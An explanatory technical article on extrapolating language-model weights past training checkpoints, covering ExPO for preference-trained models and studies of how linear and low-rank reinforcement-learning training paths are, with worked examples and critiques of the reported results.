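# Extrapolating beyond reinforcement-learning checkpoints: ExPO, AlphaRL and related methods for predicting where training goes

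## What does it mean to extrapolate a model past its last checkpoint?

Weight extrapolation produces a new version of a neural network by arithmetic instead of training. The method is to take two or more copies of the network saved at different points in its training, subtract one from another to see how its internal numbers, or weights, changed, and add more of the same change. Since 2024, researchers have tried this on large language models in the later phases of training, and several groups report extrapolated models that match, and sometimes beat, models that had several times as much training.

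The internal numbers are the model's weights. A large language model has billions of them, mostly arranged in matrices, and together they determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training changes the weights a little at every step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, and a single run can produce many. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved a checkpoint after each of 500 training steps. If each checkpoint is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, the run is a path through that space. Extrapolation predicts later points by assuming that the path continues as it has so far.

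### The stages of post-training

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, and Lambert divides it into three methods.

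Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to judge answers, for example by checking whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and RLVR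 as teaching judgment.

The usual order is SFT, then preference training, then RLVR, though the proportions have shifted considerably. By Lambert's account, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek R1 then made RLVR a large stage, running it on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (2025) kept all three stages and found that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than straight after SFT. Some runs skip stages. Six of the Olmo 3 models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

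Extrapolation needs a starting checkpoint, θ0, which is the model's weights at the start of the training stage being studied. This is the SFT model for a typical DPO run, the DPO model for the last stage of Olmo 3, and the base model for a run that skipped both SFT and DPO. Subtracting the wrong θ0 mixes the effects of several stages in one difference.

Most of the RLVR runs in this literature use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

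advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely, within limits on how much one batch can change the model. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

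In the original experiments, a learned reward model scored 64 answers per question; in RLVR, a checking program scores the answers. In both cases, the usual form of the algorithm gives every token of an answer the same advantage, even the tokens of a mistaken step in a solution that happened to come out right. This makes the signal noisy, and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes that noise central to its explanation of why RLVR runs are predictable.

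### One line and one ratio

Let θ1 be the last trained checkpoint of a stage and Δ = θ1 − θ0 the update, the total change since the stage began. The straight line through the two checkpoints is

θ(r) = θ0 + rΔ

where r is the extrapolation ratio: the distance from the starting checkpoint to the new model, divided by the distance to the last trained one. At r = 0 the formula gives back the starting checkpoint and at r = 1 the trained one. Values in between are interpolation. Values above 1 are extrapolation.

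If a single weight was 0.5000 when the stage began and 0.5010 when it ended, its update is 0.0010. At a ratio of 0.5 the weight is 0.5005, halfway between the two. At a ratio of 1.5 it is 0.5000 + 1.5 × 0.0010 = 0.5015. The simplest methods do only this, using the same ratio for every weight in the model. The formula can also be written as (1 − r)θ0 + rθ1, a weighted average of the two checkpoints. In ordinary averaging both coefficients are positive, but at a ratio of 1.5 the old checkpoint's coefficient is −0.5 and the new one's is 1.5.

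Papers measure extrapolation from different starting points. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose ExPO method amplifies the update of a preference-trained model, measures from the last trained checkpoint, so its α is zero there. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "extrapolation ratio", measure from an earlier checkpoint of the same run, at step t0, which need not be the start of the run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) uses the line between the final checkpoints of two separate runs, A and B, which started from the same checkpoint but had different rewards.

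| Line | Formula | Value at the trained endpoint | Extrapolation ratio from θ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | θ1 + αΔ | α = 0 | 1 + α |
| Two checkpoints of one run, at steps t0 and t1 | W(t0) + β[W(t1) − W(t0)] | β = 1 | β if t0 = 0; otherwise roughly [t0 + β(t1 − t0)] / t1 |
| Two runs, A and B | (1 − α)θA + αθB | α = 0 at A, α = 1 at B | No equivalent; α measures position from A |

The rough conversion for two checkpoints assumes that the weights move in a straight line at a steady pace. With checkpoints at steps 100 and 300, a β of 2 gives an estimate of the weights at step 500, which is 500/300, or about 1.67, times as far from the start as step 300. No such conversion exists for two runs, because the line from A to B generally does not pass through θ0. For two runs, an α of 1.5 means going past B by half the distance between A and B.

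Wang and colleagues also apply the same arithmetic to a model's outputs by extrapolating its logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token before they become probabilities. They call the extrapolation ratio here α too, which gives the letter a third meaning.

### SVD and R²

An update to billions of weights is too big to inspect one number at a time. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into simple parts and orders them by size. For the update ΔW to one weight matrix, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, write

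ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column of numbers and each vᵀ is a row, both scaled to unit length. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the size of each term, from largest to smallest. The first term alone is the matrix's rank-one part, and AlphaRL, the forecasting method of Cai and colleagues, uses only this term.

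Suppose an update, in units of 0.0001, is a two-by-two matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its singular values are 9 and 1. The matrix is the sum of a rank-one part, with 4.5 in all four places, and a remainder with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The rank-one part holds 81/82 of the sum of squared entries, about 99%, so dropping the remainder loses little. The compression is much greater in a real model, where a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but its rank-one part can be stored as 8,193 numbers.

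Wei and colleagues apply the same tool to updates from successive checkpoints, in a method named RELEX. They flatten each checkpoint's update of one tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) into a long row, stack the rows, and decompose the stack. The leading part then consists of a single direction in weight space, called the trajectory direction, and one coefficient per checkpoint for how far the run had moved along it. If the small update above doubles by the next checkpoint and triples by the one after, the stacked rows are (5, 4, 4, 5), (10, 8, 8, 10) and (15, 12, 12, 15), and one direction describes all of them exactly. Yet the update at each checkpoint, taken as a matrix, still has two parts. Cai and colleagues use "rank-1" to describe the update matrix at a single checkpoint, whereas Wei and colleagues use it to describe the stack of updates across checkpoints.

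R² measures how well a line fits data, with 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a line no better than the data's mean. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the line's summed squared errors to the data's summed squared distances from their mean. If a weight has moved by 1, 2, 2 and 3 units at four evenly spaced checkpoints, the best-fitting line gives 1.1, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.9. The squared errors add up to 0.2 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9.

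R² can be negative on data that wasn't used in the fit. If the same weight went on to 3 and then fell back to 2, the line would predict 3.5 and 4.1, and R² on those two points would be about −8. A high R² over a finished run therefore doesn't show whether the first part of the run would have predicted the rest. R² also depends on what the line describes. Wang and colleagues fit a line to each individual weight, whereas Wei and colleagues fit one to the coefficient along the trajectory direction, after SVD has removed much of the scatter.

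### Why arithmetic on weights can work at all

The formula does not guarantee that the new model can still write a coherent sentence, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the output, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks mixes unrelated units.

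Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out when two networks can be averaged without much increase in error. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, finished training each on the data in a different random order, and measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the two trained networks. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to 2%), the networks are linearly mode connected. When they made the copies at the very beginning of training, only the smallest network's copies were connected. For the others, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. When they made the copies later, the barrier disappeared. This took 3% of the training for ResNet-20,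 a small classifier, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Fine-tuning begins long after that point, from a fully pretrained network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) made use of this in *Model soups*, averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different training settings. They built an average from 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model, adding one model at a time and keeping it only if accuracy on held-out data did not drop. This "greedy soup" reached 81.03% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 80.38% for the best single model. A plain average of all 72 reached only 79.97%, so not every model was useful to the average, even though all had the same starting point. Weight averaging has since become common. Lambert describes developers who train specialist language models and merge them, as Cohere did for Command A.

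Later in 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic. They defined a task vector as a model's fine-tuned weights minus its pretrained weights. Adding the vectors of two tasks to one base model gave it both skills, and subtracting a vector weakened the corresponding behaviour. Extrapolating past a checkpoint amounts to adding its task vector to the base model, multiplied by a factor greater than one.

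Later work has mostly confirmed the importance of a common origin. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight low-loss lines commonly appear when two models share the early part of their training, or when the units of one have been reordered to match the other's. In a preliminary study in *Flat oceans* (2026), most pairs of small networks from a common checkpoint had low loss all along the line between them, while independently trained pairs had much larger barriers. The same study found that loss and error could stay steady along a line while the outputs visibly varied, so low loss does not prove that two models behave alike. Most of the classic evidence comes from image models, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) warns that linear mode connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision.

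Averaging two models gives a point between them, whereas extrapolation goes past the last checkpoint, where the low-loss region may end at any point. Extrapolation therefore needs the further assumption that the direction that improved the model up to θ1 will keep improving it for some distance beyond, and that distance can only be found by experiment.

### A better model, a cheaper one, or a forecast

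Researchers extrapolate for different reasons, and the same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Some want a better model than training gave them, so the test is whether the extrapolated model beats their best checkpoint. Others want the model that full training would have given them, but with less compute. Their test is how much compute they save at an equal score, after subtracting the compute used to try different ratios.

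Forecasting is a stricter goal. It aims to predict what further training will do, perhaps so that a run that is going wrong can be stopped, and the predicted model has to resemble the real later checkpoint in its faults as well as its strengths. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated logits and got better answers than continued training did, they had a better model but, strictly speaking, an inaccurate forecast. A matching score doesn't show that a forecast is accurate either, because two models can solve the same share of problems while solving different ones, or fail in different ways on the rest. Most extrapolation experiments report benchmark scores, which measure quality and the compute needed to reach it far more directly than forecast accuracy.

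## How does ExPO push a preference-trained model further?

ExPO, short for model extrapolation, continues the straight line from an SFT checkpoint θ0 through a partly or fully preference-trained checkpoint θ1:

θ_ExPO = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0)

with the same positive number α for every weight in the network. Zheng and colleagues first posted the method in April 2024, in a preprint titled *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, and published a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2025. The versions differ in design as well as in title. In the preprint, partly trained models had seen a given share of the preference data, whereas the ACL version counts the share of training steps. Its main result is that a DPO model trained for 20% of the steps outperformed the fully trained one after extrapolation.

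The idea came from model merging. ExPO treats the preference-trained model's weights as an average of the SFT model's weights and those of an unknown better model, then solves for the better model's weights. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, write this as θ1 = λθ_ExPO + (1 − λ)θ0, which gives α = 1/λ − 1. Setting α to 0.5 therefore means assuming that training stopped two thirds of the way to the better model. The equation always has a solution, but that doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is good.

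### The first-order argument

Let J(θ) be how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. For a small enough step past θ1, a first-order approximation gives

J(θ1 + αΔ) ≈ J(θ1) + α ∇J(θ1)·Δ

The gradient ∇J(θ1) gives how fast J changes as each weight increases, and its dot product with Δ is the slope of J in the direction that training took. If the slope at θ1 is positive, a small step further improves the model. The approximation predicts no gain if the slope is zero and harm if it is negative.

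So alignment must still be rising along Δ where training stopped. This requires more than successful training. If J is higher at θ1 than at θ0, the slope must have been positive somewhere between them, but it may have turned negative before θ1.

Suppose J follows a parabola along the line and peaks at an extrapolation ratio of 1.3. The best α is then 0.3. At α = 0.6 the model is only as good as θ1, and at larger values it is worse. Extrapolating to the peak improves J by only about 6% as much as training did. If training had stopped much earlier, so that the peak lay at a ratio of 3.5, extrapolating to it would improve J slightly more than training did. Under this assumption, ExPO should help undertrained models most and well-trained ones little.

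The approximation also needs αΔ to be small. Zheng and colleagues motivate this by observing that alignment training makes "only small parameter changes without injecting new knowledge". In their own DPO runs, the learning rate peaked at 0.0000005 and then decayed, and one pass over about 60,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 takes fewer than 500 steps. Their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so even a weight that moved in the same direction throughout would end up only about 0.0001 from where it began. SFT usually runs at a learning rate ten or more times higher, so its updates are larger.

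The risk depends on the absolute size of αΔ, so a large α can be safe. Multiplying a very short run's update by 20 may still change the network only slightly.

### Choosing α

To choose α, Zheng and colleagues built the extrapolated model for each candidate value, generated answers to about 1,000 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and scored the answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. They kept the α with the highest average score.

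The 2024 experiments tested four or five values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 on twelve publicly released models. The best value was 0.1 for one model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and 0.5 for seven others. Since 0.5 was the largest value tested, the best α for those seven may well have been higher.

The search requires generating and scoring four or five thousand answers per model but involves no training, so it takes little compute compared with a DPO run. However, it needs a separate reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, and the user has to know roughly what range to search. That range was 5 to 30 for a model trained on 5% of the data but 0.2 to 0.6 for one trained on 40%, so a new user with a half-finished run might need a wider search that takes more compute.

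A reward model is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that in RLHF, true quality starts to fall once a model's output probabilities diverge too far from those of the model it started from. The learned reward can keep rising after that point. Choosing α by reward alone could therefore overshoot, so a cautious user would check a few answers at the chosen value by some other means.

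### Partly trained DPO models

The controlled experiments tested the idea that undertrained models gain the most from extrapolation. In the 2024 version, the team used DPO to train separate copies of Zephyr-7B-SFT on different shares of the UltraFeedback data, then extrapolated each resulting model. The rewards below are averages on the development prompts.

| Share of data used for DPO | Reward after DPO | After extra training on the development set | After ExPO | Best α | Extrapolation ratio |
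|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 3.33 | 4.79 | 25 | 26 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

DPO on 10% of the data followed by ExPO scored 5.82, compared with 5.66 for DPO alone on the full dataset. Using 20% of the data raised the score with ExPO to 6.08, the best result in the experiment. ExPO also greatly improved the model trained on 5% of the data, but it still scored below DPO on the full dataset, perhaps because such a short training run gives a noisy direction for extrapolation.

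The best extrapolated model came from a shorter run, not the longest one. If all five runs had followed the same straight path, extrapolating each would have reached about the same best reward, allowing for the coarseness of the search. Their rewards after extrapolation ranged from 4.79 to 6.08, so their updates must have pointed in different directions, some better than others. More training data improved the trained model at every step in the table, but past the 20% mark it made the update a worse direction for extrapolation. One likely reason is that a longer run learns more of the dataset's incidental patterns along with the preferences, and ExPO amplifies both.

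The comparison is slightly uneven because ExPO used the development prompts to choose α and plain DPO did not. To address this, the team trained each DPO model further on the development set, including its preference labels, which ExPO never used. The third column shows the results. The partly trained models improved by between 0.03 and 0.20, and the fully trained model got very slightly worse.

That accounts for the extra data but not for the use of a reward model, which was itself trained on preferences and whose scores helped only ExPO. The same reward model also scored the final results, so the ExPO column reports the highest of several scores on the prompts used to pick it, which is bound to inflate the results somewhat. A stricter control would run DPO at several learning rates or strengths and use the same reward model to select the best result. Still, a rise from 4.37 to 6.08 is far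 too large to come from picking the best of four candidates by luck.

### Released models from 1.8B to 70B parameters

The tests on released models used a different judge and different prompts. For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if the tested answers were as long as the reference ones. In MT-Bench, the other benchmark, GPT-4 grades answers in 80 short conversations.

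Zheng and colleagues report improvements on both benchmarks for models from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The preprint's AlpacaEval results for eight of the models show roughly how large the improvements are.

| Model | Win rate, before → after | LC win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 8.5% → 11.5% | 10.2% → 11.7% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 11.2% → 15.6% | 15.5% → 17.6% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 16.0% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% |
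| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 8.4% → 10.6% | 10.3% → 13.6% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 11.0% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO-full | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 15.0% → 18.2% | 18.3% → 19.5% |
| Starling-7B-beta | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% |

These are old models and the absolute scores are now of historical interest only, but the differences still bear on the method. All eight models improved. The largest gain was Tulu-2-DPO-70B's, at 7.0 points of raw win rate and 4.5 of LC win rate. Zephyr-7B-beta had the smallest raw gain, 0.1 points, and Starling-7B-beta the smallest LC gain, 0.6. (The preprint's text mentions gains of up to 10.5 and 6.8 points, which do not match anything in its own table.)

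The three Tulu models were trained on the same preference data with the same settings, and the larger models gained more. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that a stronger starting model learns the preferences better, which gives a more accurate Δ. Three models are weak evidence for a scaling trend, and the training recipe seems to matter about as much as size, since the three Zephyr models all have 7 billion parameters but their LC gains ranged from 0.8 to 3.3 points.

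The training algorithm does not explain the spread either. The largest and smallest raw gains both came from models trained with DPO, Tulu and Zephyr. Starling, which was trained using reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge, fell in between. ExPO seems able to extend models trained with any of the alignment algorithms in this group.

The reward model's score also did not predict the benefit very well. It rose by 0.28 for both Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Starling-7B-beta, but Tulu gained 4.5 points of LC win rate and Starling only 0.6. A reward model that can rank several values of α for one model may still be a poor measure of how much improvement a human reader would notice.

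If preference training adds no knowledge, extrapolating it shouldn't add or remove much either. The 2024 experiments tested this on twelve models using standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than one point for every model. Scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, rose for all twelve, by up to 4.7 points.

Arithmetic results were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, six models improved and six got worse. Zephyr-7B-alpha's score doubled from 14.0 to 28.3, while a Llama-3-8B model trained with several rounds of DPO dropped from 67.3 to 59.6. ExPO probably didn't teach Zephyr arithmetic but changed how the models set out their answers, which helped Zephyr and hurt the Llama model. A user who chose α on chat prompts alone would have missed the Llama model's 7.7-point drop.

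### Better answers and longer ones

ExPO raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by an average of 3.3 points and the length-controlled win rate by 2.1. The raw rate rose by more in six of the eight results. This suggests that ExPO made answers longer as well as better, and that about a third of the apparent improvement came from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The bias toward longer answers predates ExPO. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploits length across a range of settings on two standard feedback datasets. People who compare answers often prefer the more detailed one, and a model can learn to write longer answers without adding detail. Adding a length penalty to DPO improved length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20% with no significant increase in verbosity.

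The same thing happened in the Tulu models that ExPO later extended. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured how much DPO had improved them on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, a variant that compares answers of similar length. The 7B, 13B and 70B models gained 4.73, 6.47 and 8.33 points on AlpacaEval, and 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96 on AdapAlpaca. DPO had made the models better, but about 1.4 or 1.5 points of each AlpacaEval gain came from longer answers.

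The mathematics of DPO suggests why extrapolation would carry this further. RLHF and DPO both aim for a model π1 that satisfies

π1(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π0 is the starting model, R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The logarithm of π1/π0 is then R/β plus a constant for each prompt. If the update is small enough for the network to respond linearly, going to an extrapolation ratio of 1 + α multiplies this log ratio by about 1 + α. The result is roughly the model that training would have aimed for with β divided by 1 + α. For the fully trained Zephyr model, with a β of 0.01 and an α of 0.3, it corresponds to a β of about 0.0077.

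On this account ExPO loosens the tie to the SFT model after the fact, and does so for everything in R. If R mixes a preference for accuracy with a preference for length, both get the same multiplier. DPO gives length an easy way in, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

β Σ log[π1(token)/π0(token)]

A longer answer adds more terms to the implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this reward correlates only weakly with length on DPO's training data, but substantially on answers that the trained model writes itself. Checking only the training data would therefore miss most of the length bias.

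Length-controlled (LC) scores reduce the distortion but may not remove it. The correction fits a statistical model to the judge's decisions and predicts the outcome for answers of equal length. This requires both long and short answers from each tested model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If an extrapolated model nearly always writes long answers, its LC win rate is a guess about how it would do with shorter ones, based on very few examples.

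Extrapolation doesn't have to favour longer answers, though. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) added an extrapolation step between rounds of DPO, each with fresh preference data. The final LC win rate was 31.73%, compared with 29.95% for the same procedure without extrapolation, and the raw win rate was 39.38%, compared with 37.64%. The two gains, 1.78 and 1.74 points, are nearly equal, so longer answers probably explain little of them. The gains are also modest, and the method still requires every round of training, so it lacks ExPO's main advantage.

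### Which pairs of checkpoints work

ExPO's formula can be applied to any two models with the same architecture. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues tried four other kinds of pair, with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and none benefited.

Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models that came from different base models easily led to collapse. This fits the evidence on linear mode connectivity, since the two had no recent common starting point. Extrapolating between two versions of OpenChat fine-tuned from the same base, or between two preference-trained versions of Google's Gemma, caused no collapse but brought no improvement either. In both cases the newer model had probably not been trained on top of the older one. If so, no training run had followed the path from the older weights to the newer ones, and there was no reason for the reward to keep rising along it, even if each model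 could still improve along its own path.

In the fourth pair, a Mistral base model and its SFT version, the second model was itself trained from the first, but extrapolation still made the answers worse. Zheng and colleagues say this is because SFT does not directly optimize for human preferences and because much of what it teaches is format, such as where a turn begins and ends. Once a model has learned the right format, making that change 1.5 times as large brings no benefit.

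Lin and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 52,000 instruction examples, kept two SFT checkpoints of each, and extrapolated all eight away from the base models with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Seven of the eight improved on an average of five benchmarks. The largest gain from a single checkpoint was Qwen2-7B's, from 67.60 to 70.92 at an α of 0.5. For Mistral-Nemo, one checkpoint rose from 48.58 to 48.79 and the other slipped from 48.53 to 48.41. (The printed average for the second is 45.53, but its five scores average 48.53, which turns an apparent gain into a small loss.)

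The effect was uneven across benchmarks. Almost all of Qwen2-7B's average gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 41.62 to 58.26. One checkpoint of Qwen1.5-14B gained nearly 13 points on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam and lost almost 4 on a coding test. Lin and colleagues also chose α using the same benchmarks they report, so the gains are somewhat inflated.

The two findings can both be right, because they measure the objective J in different ways. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reward model scored the answers highly, while Lin and colleagues tested whether the answers were correct. The slope of J along Δ can be negative for reward-model scores and positive for correctness. The amount of SFT probably matters too, since 52,000 examples is a short run, and a short run is more likely to stop while its benchmark scores are still rising. ExPO is therefore not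 limited to extrapolating from an SFT checkpoint to a preference-trained one, though that pairing still has the most evidence. Wei and colleagues have since used ExPO as a baseline on RLVR runs.

A preference-trained model can also have more than one update to amplify. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trained one DPO model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness from a common SFT model, averaged them, and then added further multiples of both updates. If the averaging weights add up to 1, the result can be written as

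θ0 + a·Δ_help + b·Δ_harm

and the choice of a and b sets the balance between the two aims without further training. For Llama-3-8B on the AlpacaEval prompts, the helpfulness score was 0.54 after SFT, 3.70 after DPO for helpfulness, and 12.06 after extrapolation. The harm score, where lower is better, was −11.24 after DPO for harmlessness and −12.24 after extrapolation. On another set of prompts, Vicuna, the extrapolated model was slightly worse on harm than either DPO model.

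Liu's helpfulness gain over SFT is more than three times DPO's, and much larger than any gain in ExPO's tests of fully trained models. Both scores come from learned models released with the training data. At that point these models may be rewarding something other than helpfulness. Checking this would require a comparison by human readers, or at least by an unrelated judge with length held constant.

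## How straight and how simple is the path that RL training takes?

ExPO extends a line through two checkpoints without assuming that further training would have followed it. Methods that forecast an RLVR run do make that assumption, so they need the run to follow a regular path. Four groups have measured this regularity. Three found the path nearly straight and simple enough to describe with very few numbers, while the fourth found that straight lines often predict it badly. The groups measured different things, and pure noise would produce some of the same results.

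### One part of each weight matrix

Cai and colleagues took the update to each weight matrix at a single checkpoint, kept only the update's rank-one part, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the training algorithms included GRPO and close relatives such as DAPO. The rank-one models did slightly worse than the real checkpoints early in training and matched them later. The result also held for Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on it won 65% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its rank-one version won 62%.

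Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering 99% of the gains from RL, but they divide the rank-one model's accuracy by the trained model's, so their figure includes accuracy the base model already had. If a base model solves 60% of problems and the trained model 80%, a rank-one model that solves 79.2% has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of the gain.

The rank-one part is also small. In the DAPO runs it had on average 19.3% of the update's size (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and so less than 4% of the sum of squares. Enlarging it to the full update's size means multiplying it by about five, but accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of that size, more than three times the part's original size. The rank-one part is enough to recover the accuracy, but several of the other large SVD parts also improved reasoning substantially when used alone.

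Cai and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of training, including distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. Offline distillation uses text the stronger model wrote, and on-policy distillation uses text the model being trained writes itself.

| Training method | Average size of update | Rank-one part's share of that size | MATH-500 score with the rank-one part alone |
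|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

They conclude that SFT and offline distillation lack the property. But the scores in the last column fall steadily as the updates get larger, and they don't follow the rank-one part's share. Offline distillation has the second-highest share and the lowest score. If the scores are relative accuracies, as in the main results, then 2.5% is far below what the untouched base model would get, so the rank-one SFT update must have broken the model. That is not very surprising, because the SFT update was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO one and the experiment put all of that size into the rank-one part.

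This can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the top 90% of the SVD parts still left the SFT model at only 46.75%. Enlargement hardly matters when so many parts are kept, so SFT does seem to depend on many small parts. DPO and on-policy distillation fall in between, which suggests that RL differs from other training methods in degree.

### Single weights and single tokens

Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line to each weight against training step, using a run's saved checkpoints and no decomposition. They did this for twelve RL runs and one SFT run. The RL runs used GRPO, REINFORCE++ or GSPO to train models from the Qwen and Llama families with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

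In every RL run, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, and between 70% and 82% of weights had an R² above 0.7. The learning rate and optimizer made little difference. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the median was 0.845 at the usual learning rate of 0.000001 and 0.835 at ten times that rate. It was 0.810 with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. The main exceptions were the weights in normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These weights followed much less regular paths. The figures exclude weights that never changed.

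The SFT run had a median R² of only 0.426, and 26% of its weights had an R² above 0.7. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which none of the RL runs used, and trained it on GSM8K with a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual RL rate. Any of these differences could have made the path less straight, which weakens the comparison with RL.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's outputs change linearly over training. They had the base model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, then computed the probability each checkpoint assigned to each token in those same solutions, given the text before it. They fitted a line to the logarithm of each token's probability across checkpoints, and the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. The tokens whose probabilities changed most tended to fit a line best. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens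 inside calculations hardly changed.

The output measurements are probably more informative for forecasting than the weight measurements, because a network's weights can change in many small ways with almost no effect on what it writes. However, the outputs were measured on solutions from the base model, and a trained model may write text that the base model almost never would. The regular path found in the outputs may not hold for that text.

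### One direction for a whole run

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 500 steps, found each tensor's trajectory direction over the whole run, and measured how far the tensor had moved along it at every step. For most tensors, a line fitted these distances with an R² above 0.98. When they replaced every tensor's update with only its movement along that direction, the model kept nearly all of its improvement on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The same was true of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

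Wei and colleagues present 0.98 as a sign of much greater regularity than the 0.7 that Wang and colleagues found for single weights. Some improvement was inevitable, though, because the distance along the trajectory direction is a weighted sum over all the weights in a tensor, often millions of them, and the random fluctuations of single weights largely cancel in such a sum.

A high R² along a direction also doesn't measure how much of the movement was in that direction. Wei and colleagues give a figure for one large matrix in the model's fourteenth layer. The first part of its path accounted for 81.4% of the variance within the five leading parts.

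This result describes a path over many checkpoints, while the 19.3% found by Cai and colleagues describes a single update matrix, so the two don't conflict.

### Fitting the past and predicting the future

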